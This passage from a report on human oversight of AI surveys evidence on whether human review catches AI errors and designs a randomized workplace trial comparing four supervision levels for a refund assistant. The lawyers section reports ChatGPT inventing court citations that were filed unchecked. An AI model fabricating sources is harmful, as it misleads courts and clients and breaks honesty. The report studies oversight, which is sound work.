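The study also does not measure compliance with the law. It excludes calls that the law required the county to investigate, because screeners had no choice about them. For the remaining calls, the rules allowed screeners to override a mandatory label with a supervisor's approval, but the paper does not report how often they obtained it.

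Green cites this study as an exception to the general pattern, but it also gives some support to Green's case for oversight of the whole system. The screeners corrected many individual decisions, but the paper's discussion implies that they had not detected the underlying fault. Finding it required someone to compare the algorithm's inputs with the correct records.

### Lawyers who file without checking

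Courts provide the clearest examples of people being held responsible for an AI's mistakes. A lawyer who files a document is responsible for its contents, including any cases it cites. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over the brief mentioned earlier, which cited invented cases. One lawyer had done the research with ChatGPT, and the other, nominally the reviewer, had signed the brief without checking it.

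Green's worry about blame applies less to these lawyers than to child welfare call screeners, who have no say in which algorithm the county buys. The lawyers chose the tool themselves, had full authority over the brief and could have looked up each case in minutes.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material, mostly false citations. It held several hundred decisions by late 2025 and has continued to grow. Some people still file unchecked work even though they are personally responsible for it and risk a fine.

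The count does not show how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI. A thousand cases would be one in 1,000 if there had been a million such filings, and one in 100,000 if there had been 100 million. The count is also incomplete, because a case enters the database only if someone notices the false citation and a court deals with it in a decision. When a lawyer catches the error before filing, there is no public record that the check worked.

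A rising count doesn't prove that lawyers are becoming more careless, because they may be using AI more, or judges and opponents may be checking citations more often. To estimate the rate of false citations, researchers could draw a random sample of filings and look up every citation. To learn whether supervision helps, they would also need to know which filings used AI and how the lawyers checked those filings.

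### A reviewer on paper and a rule that is kept

If a law requires a person to approve each decision, a log of approvals can show that the company obeyed it. An auditor still has to compare the decisions with the rule to find out whether they were lawful, especially when approval fatigue leads people to click without reading. The table shows which studies made this comparison.

| Study | Rule | Did researchers check whether the rule was kept? | Did they compare levels of supervision? |
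|---|---|---|---|
| Gaudeul and colleagues | No preference by gender or nationality | Yes, across many choices | Only AI advice with no AI |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | Supervisor's approval to drop a "mandatory" case | No | No |
| Vedadi and colleagues (g-AMIE) | No individual medical advice during the interview | Yes | No |
| Hossain and colleagues | The user's instructions to an office agent | Yes | No, only different approval prompts |
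| Yan | The user's instructions to an agent | Yes | Yes |

Charlotin's database is not in the table because it records only breaches that came to light.

Experimental evidence on compliance is very limited. Yan's is the only experiment in the table that both measures compliance with rules and compares levels of supervision. In that experiment, approving each action worked better than setting rules in advance, but the workday was simulated and the rules were one user's wishes rather than a law. The physicians overseeing g-AMIE reviewed its interviews too late to affect its compliance.

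Kaya and Bogers (2026) describe the same gap in hiring research, where studies comparing the fairness of decisions by people, by AI and by people with AI "remain scarce" despite a large literature on fair hiring algorithms. None of the experiments in the table randomly assigned working professionals to approve each decision, review finished work or check a sample, and audited the results against a legal rule. Until someone does, an employer that relies on human approval to comply with the law will have to audit its own decisions to find out whether that approval works.

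## Designing a study that measures all four outcomes

An employer could run the missing experiment in its own office. Most existing research took place outside workplaces. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that work on overseeing AI consists mainly of theory and controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven only simulated the AI.

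### Four groups in one office

Suppose the online shop now employs a few hundred clerks who all use the refund assistant. Researchers randomly assign each clerk to one of four levels of supervision:

- **Approve each action:** the clerk approves every email and payment before it takes effect.
- **Approve the plan:** the clerk corrects the assistant's plan for a batch of requests, and the assistant carries it out.
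- **Review finished work:** the clerk reads every completed request and repairs the bad ones.
- **Review a risk-ranked sample:** a program ranks the completed requests by how likely they are to be wrong, and the clerk reads the riskiest fifth.

Everything else should be the same for all four groups, including the version of the assistant and the order records on the screen. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that differences between interfaces can distort a comparison. It also recommends measuring people's expertise and experience with AI before assigning them, so that each group gets a similar mix. Its 33 guidelines draw on established practice in medicine and psychology, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves studies of AI.

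Some clerks will not keep to their assigned level of supervision. A clerk who should only approve plans may read every email anyway, so the software should record what each clerk opens. The main analysis should still compare clerks by their assigned group, because moving the ones who read everything into another group would fill that group with unusually careful people.

The researchers should plant errors before the clerks or the ranking program see the assistant's work. If the ranking leaves a planted error out of the sample, that error counts as missed. A misread delivery date that doesn't appear in the plan also counts as missed. If the study counted only the errors clerks saw, it would measure how well they check, but not how many errors each level of supervision lets through.

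### Calculating escaped errors and throughput

Let *p* be the share of tasks the assistant gets wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of correct tasks that review spoils. The share of tasks that are wrong after supervision is

Escaped errors = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first term covers errors that nobody caught, and the second covers errors that reviewers introduced, as when Dell'Acqua's recruiters overruled good advice. An error should count towards *d* only if the clerk also repairs it.

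Even a small *f* matters when most of the work is correct. If the assistant gets 5% of tasks wrong and clerks catch 40% of those errors, 3% of tasks remain wrong. If the clerks also spoil 2% of the correct tasks, the figure rises to 4.9%, almost the same as without review. To measure *f*, the researchers need to keep the assistant's original drafts and compare them with the final versions.

Throughput = accepted tasks ÷ all human time

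Human time includes time spent on approving, checking and repairing, and on corrections that fail. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of how US states could check food-aid payments, also counts that time as a cost.

### Three ways to spend 2,000 minutes

Suppose the assistant completes 1,000 tasks and gets 50 wrong, and the shop has 2,000 minutes for review. Clerks could check every task for two minutes and catch 40% of the errors, or check 200 tasks for ten minutes each and catch 80% of the errors in them. A random sample of 200 tasks would contain about ten errors, while the 200 tasks ranked riskiest contain 35 in this example.

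The table is based on three assumptions: reviewers introduce no errors into correct work, a clerk takes 15 minutes to fix an error found in review, and an error found later takes an hour to fix.

| | Check all 1,000 | Random 200 | Risk-ranked 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Errors left | 30 | 42 | 22 |
| Detection rate across all 50 errors | 40% | 16% | 56% |
| Tasks per hour, counting review and immediate repair | 26.1 | 28.3 | 24.8 |
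| Tasks per hour, also counting later repair | 14.6 | 12.9 | 16.0 |

Clerks who check a risk-ranked sample leave the fewest errors, but at first they seem to have the lowest throughput because they find more errors to repair. Clerks who check a random sample seem fastest because they miss most errors. Counting later repairs reverses the order, so the researchers should follow each task for some weeks after the clerk finishes it.

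Checking the risk-ranked sample catches more errors than checking everything only if the 200 riskiest tasks contain more than 25 of the 50 errors. The comparison also depends on the assumed detection rates, so the study would have to test whether ten minutes of checking catches twice as many errors as two minutes.

Checking everything is less attractive if clerks sometimes spoil correct work, because they would review 950 correct tasks, compared with 190 in the random sample. If they spoil about 1.6% of the correct tasks they review, checking everything leaves as many errors as checking the random sample.

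An organization that checks only high-risk tasks will not notice if its risk ranking starts to miss a new kind of error. In the food-aid simulation, the AI's ability to flag errors mattered less when ordinary review continued alongside it. Reviewing only flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to the target error rate when the AI flagged every error it could detect, and 17 when it flagged fewer. Adding ordinary review raised those numbers to 27 and 25.

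The shop could do something similar by using 20 of its 200 checks on random tasks from outside the high-risk group. But the 800 tasks outside that group contain only 15 errors, so 20 checks would have about a 30% chance of including even one. The shop would need to combine results from many batches.

### How many clerks the study needs

Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Suppose the shop wants to be able to detect a difference of that size between two groups. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* gives a formula that applies equally well to clerks:

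n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂)] ÷ (d₁ − d₂)²

Here *n* is the number of planted errors in each group, and *d₁* and *d₂* are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.17 and 0.05, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1886 ÷ 0.0144, or about 103 planted errors per group.

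This would be enough if every error went to a different clerk. But a careful clerk is likely to catch several errors and a careless one to miss several, so three results from one person provide less information than one result from each of three people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* explains the usual correction, which is to multiply the sample size by the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

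Here *m* is the number of planted errors per clerk and ρ (rho) is the correlation between results from the same clerk. With three errors per clerk and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.6. Each group then needs about 165 planted errors, or 55 clerks, and the whole study needs 220 clerks.

Planting more errors per clerk can only partly replace recruiting more clerks. With ten errors each, a group would still need 39 clerks, and it would need at least 31 however many errors were planted. The correlation of 0.3 is also a guess, and a small pilot study could provide a better estimate. If the correlation were 0.5, each group would need 69 clerks.

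These formulas are less reliable when an outcome is rare. A group with a 5% detection rate would catch only about eight of its 165 planted errors. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* suggests using simulation to calculate power in such cases.

The study may need to be larger for other reasons:

- **A stricter standard of evidence.** The guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could mislead a young field. That would raise the number to about 94 clerks per group. It would also help with the problem of multiple comparisons, since four groups form six pairs.
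- **Showing that less supervision is nearly as good.** Failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two levels are equally safe. If both really catch 40% of errors, ruling out a loss of more than ten percentage points takes about 200 clerks per group.
- **Clerks who talk to each other.** If one clerk tells colleagues about a strange refund, they may all start checking more carefully. The researchers can assign whole teams to the same level, but results within a team will then be correlated. With teams of five, three errors per clerk and an average correlation of 0.1 within a team, each group needs 17 teams, or 85 clerks.

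Testing whether the best level of supervision depends on the workload would take roughly four times as many people as testing the effect of supervision alone.

### How often to plant errors

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In an experiment reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

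Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons of this kind. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to say they had seen one, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average shift may be exaggerated.

A study with frequent planted errors will therefore make clerks look more vigilant than they are in ordinary work. How many errors a study can plant without this effect depends on how often the assistant itself makes mistakes. If it gets 5% of drafts wrong, planting three errors in 300 drafts raises the error rate only to 6%. If it gets 0.5% wrong, the same three errors triple the rate to 1.5%. Spreading the three errors over 3,000 drafts would raise it only to 0.6%.

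An employer may also want to plant errors to keep people alert, and frequent errors work better for that purpose. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to search 250 displays of Ls for a letter T, which appeared in 10% of them. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that all contained a T and gave feedback after each extra display, and false alarms remained rare.

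When Becker and colleagues used two kinds of target, the benefit for each kind depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. By the same logic, planting wrong amounts may not help a clerk notice a missing signature. The best source of planted errors is probably the assistant's own past mistakes, in roughly the proportions they occur.

Greater alertness can also lead to more false alarms. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, ran a field experiment with 290 people who labelled images of blood cells. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the ordinary images. In the test images, which came with feedback, they appeared in 20% for some participants and 50% for others. The 50% group missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms.

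By the formula for escaped errors, planting errors frequently can leave more errors in the final work even if clerks detect a larger share of them. Suppose it raises detection from 40% to 60%, but clerks start spoiling 2% of correct work. Out of 1,000 tasks, 20 of the original 50 errors now escape instead of 30, but the clerks add 19 new ones, for a total of 39. A false alarm does less harm if the clerk rechecks the draft and leaves it unchanged, although it still takes time.

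Other evidence on planted errors as a safeguard is less encouraging. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only one of seven remedies in an earlier set of experiments helped people find rare targets. That remedy, a burst of frequent targets with feedback, also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each image.

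The main study should therefore plant errors rarely and give no feedback on them until the end. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item was associated with a larger effect of rarity, and few clerks get that kind of feedback at work. If the shop also wants to test planted errors as a safeguard, it can add groups that receive them at different rates. *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021) describes a phishing experiment that did this with suspicious emails, at rates of 1%, 5% and 20%.

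### What to tell the clerks

Telling clerks about the planted errors could change how they work, but secretly testing employees could damage their trust in the employer and would be hard to justify ethically. Airport security uses a compromise. Many countries require a system that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners about the test as soon as they respond, so screeners know that tests happen but not when the next one will come.

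The shop could tell clerks that the study is about how people work with the assistant and that some requests are tests, without saying which requests or what is wrong with them. A general warning like this can be honest without revealing the answers. Anthropic's testers knew that they were being evaluated but not on what, and participants in *Looks Fine to Me* knew that the automated tests covered only basic functionality.

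Employees may find it hard to refuse a request from their employer, so someone other than their manager should ask them to take part. Managers should not see individual results, because clerks who feared consequences for low scores, such as the retraining airport screeners have to do, would not behave as they normally do. At the end, the researchers should tell clerks which errors were planted and let them withdraw their data.

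The researchers also have to protect customers, because a clerk may catch a planted error only after the email has gone out. They can do this by planting errors only in requests from invented customers, whose email and payment accounts they control. These requests have to look like all the others, or clerks will learn to recognise them.

### Running long enough for fatigue and learning

An hour in a laboratory is too short for this study. In the flight simulator, complacency took about 20 minutes to appear, but habits at work may take weeks to form. Raees and Papangelis note that few studies examine how reliance develops over time. Eight weeks would be a reasonable compromise between learning about these habits and limiting the study's cost.

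If each clerk receives three planted errors, one could come in the first week, one in the middle of the study and one in the last week. The researchers should randomly choose in advance how many requests each clerk will handle that day before the error appears. Planting errors at a fixed time of day could make it hard to distinguish fatigue from haste, a problem that Anthropic's experiment may have had.

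The 220 clerks would provide 220 results from the first week and 220 from the last. That is enough to show a large overall decline in detection, but 55 results per group each week are too few to show whether the decline is faster at one level of supervision than another.

Clerks may also improve. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed far more silent defects after they saw how their first solutions performed. The shop should pass on customers' complaints as usual, but at the same speed in every group, so that no group learns faster by getting feedback sooner.

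After the eight weeks, each clerk could switch to a second level of supervision. The study could then compare levels within the same person as well as between people, as Agarwal and colleagues planned to do in their experiment. Habits from the first level could carry over to the second, however. *Stuck on Suggestions* left two weeks between its conditions, but a break that helps people forget particular images may not undo eight weeks of habit. Even if habits carry over, the comparison from the first eight weeks would still be valid.

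### Measuring trust and reliance separately

In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) tested the widely used 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and developed a three-item version. On the short version, people rate from 1 to 7 how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it. In one test, people who read about an assistant that had served them badly rated it 2.66 on average on this version, while those who read about a good one rated it 5.22.

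Clerks could complete the short version every week and the long one at the beginning and end. The long version is useful because it also covers suspicion, for example whether the system is deceptive. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) examined whether trust and distrust are separate attitudes. McGrath and colleagues found that the 12 items fall into a trust group and a distrust group, though this could be due to the wording of the items.

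To measure calibrated trust, the researchers should ask separately how much people trust the assistant with ordinary returns and with damaged goods, then compare the answers with its accuracy on each. They should also compare these trust scores with behaviour, because McGrath and colleagues tested only whether their scales predict what people say they would do in short written scenarios.

The researchers can use the logs to measure over-reliance as the share of planted errors that clerks accept, and under-reliance as the share of correct drafts that they reject or needlessly rewrite. They should also log how often clerks open the order record before approving a draft. They should ask clerks a separate question about their confidence in the finished work, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that a new display made people more confident without helping them catch more errors.

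A more precise measure is the weight of advice, which requires people to give their own answer before they see the assistant's:

Weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a clerk first calculates a refund of $60, the assistant suggests $90 and the clerk settles on $75, the weight given to the advice is 0.5, because the clerk moved halfway from the first figure to the suggested one. A weight of 0 means the clerk ignored the advice, and 1 means the clerk accepted it fully. This measure belongs in a separate session after the main study, because having clerks answer before they see the advice can itself reduce over-reliance.

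### Auditing compliance and weighing errors

To measure compliance, auditors should check a random sample of finished requests from every group, including requests that no clerk looked at. The auditors should not know which group a request came from, so the researchers should remove approval marks and times and mix the requests together. At least two auditors should judge each request separately. The guidelines suggest requiring an agreement score above 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. In the g-AMIE study, only one evaluator judged each consultation.

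Breaches may be rare, so the sample has to be large. Telling a breach rate of 2% from one of 5% takes about 590 audited requests per group, and more when the same clerk handles several of them. Auditors can't judge whether clerks followed rules about supervision, such as a requirement to read every email, without learning which group each clerk was in. The researchers can use the software's logs to check compliance with those rules.

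Counting errors gives a misspelled name the same weight as a payment to the wrong person. Severity can also change when the number of errors does not. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it did make the effects larger.

Suppose five of the 50 errors in the earlier example are serious, and the shop considers each as harmful as 20 minor ones. Checking everything leaves three serious errors and 27 minor ones, equivalent to 87 minor errors. The risk-ranked sample leaves 22 errors, equivalent to 41 minor ones if the sample includes all five serious errors and 117 if it includes none of them. The ranking should therefore account for how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is.

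The shop must choose these weights before it sees the results, or it could pick the ones that favour the cheapest level of supervision. The researchers should publish the weights and the planned comparisons in advance, and state what result would lead the shop to change its policy, such as at least 20% more throughput with no increase in weighted errors.

### Repeating the study when the model changes

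The researchers should use the same version of the assistant throughout the study. If the supplier forces an update, all four groups should switch on the same day, and the researchers should analyse the data from before and after the update separately.

AI systems that differ only slightly in accuracy can need substantially different amounts of supervision. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. For each system to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

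A new model may also make the old risk ranking less useful. Suppose the new model makes 20 errors in 1,000 tasks instead of 50, but only eight of those 20 are in the 200 tasks ranked riskiest. If clerks detect errors at the same rates as before, 12 errors remain when they check every task and about 14 remain when they check only those 200, so checking the sample is no longer better.

The shop doesn't have to repeat the whole study after every update. Auditing a random sample of the new model's work would show how often it is wrong and whether the ranking still finds its errors. If the error rate or the ranking's accuracy has changed much, the shop should plant a new set of errors based on the new model's mistakes and measure detection again.
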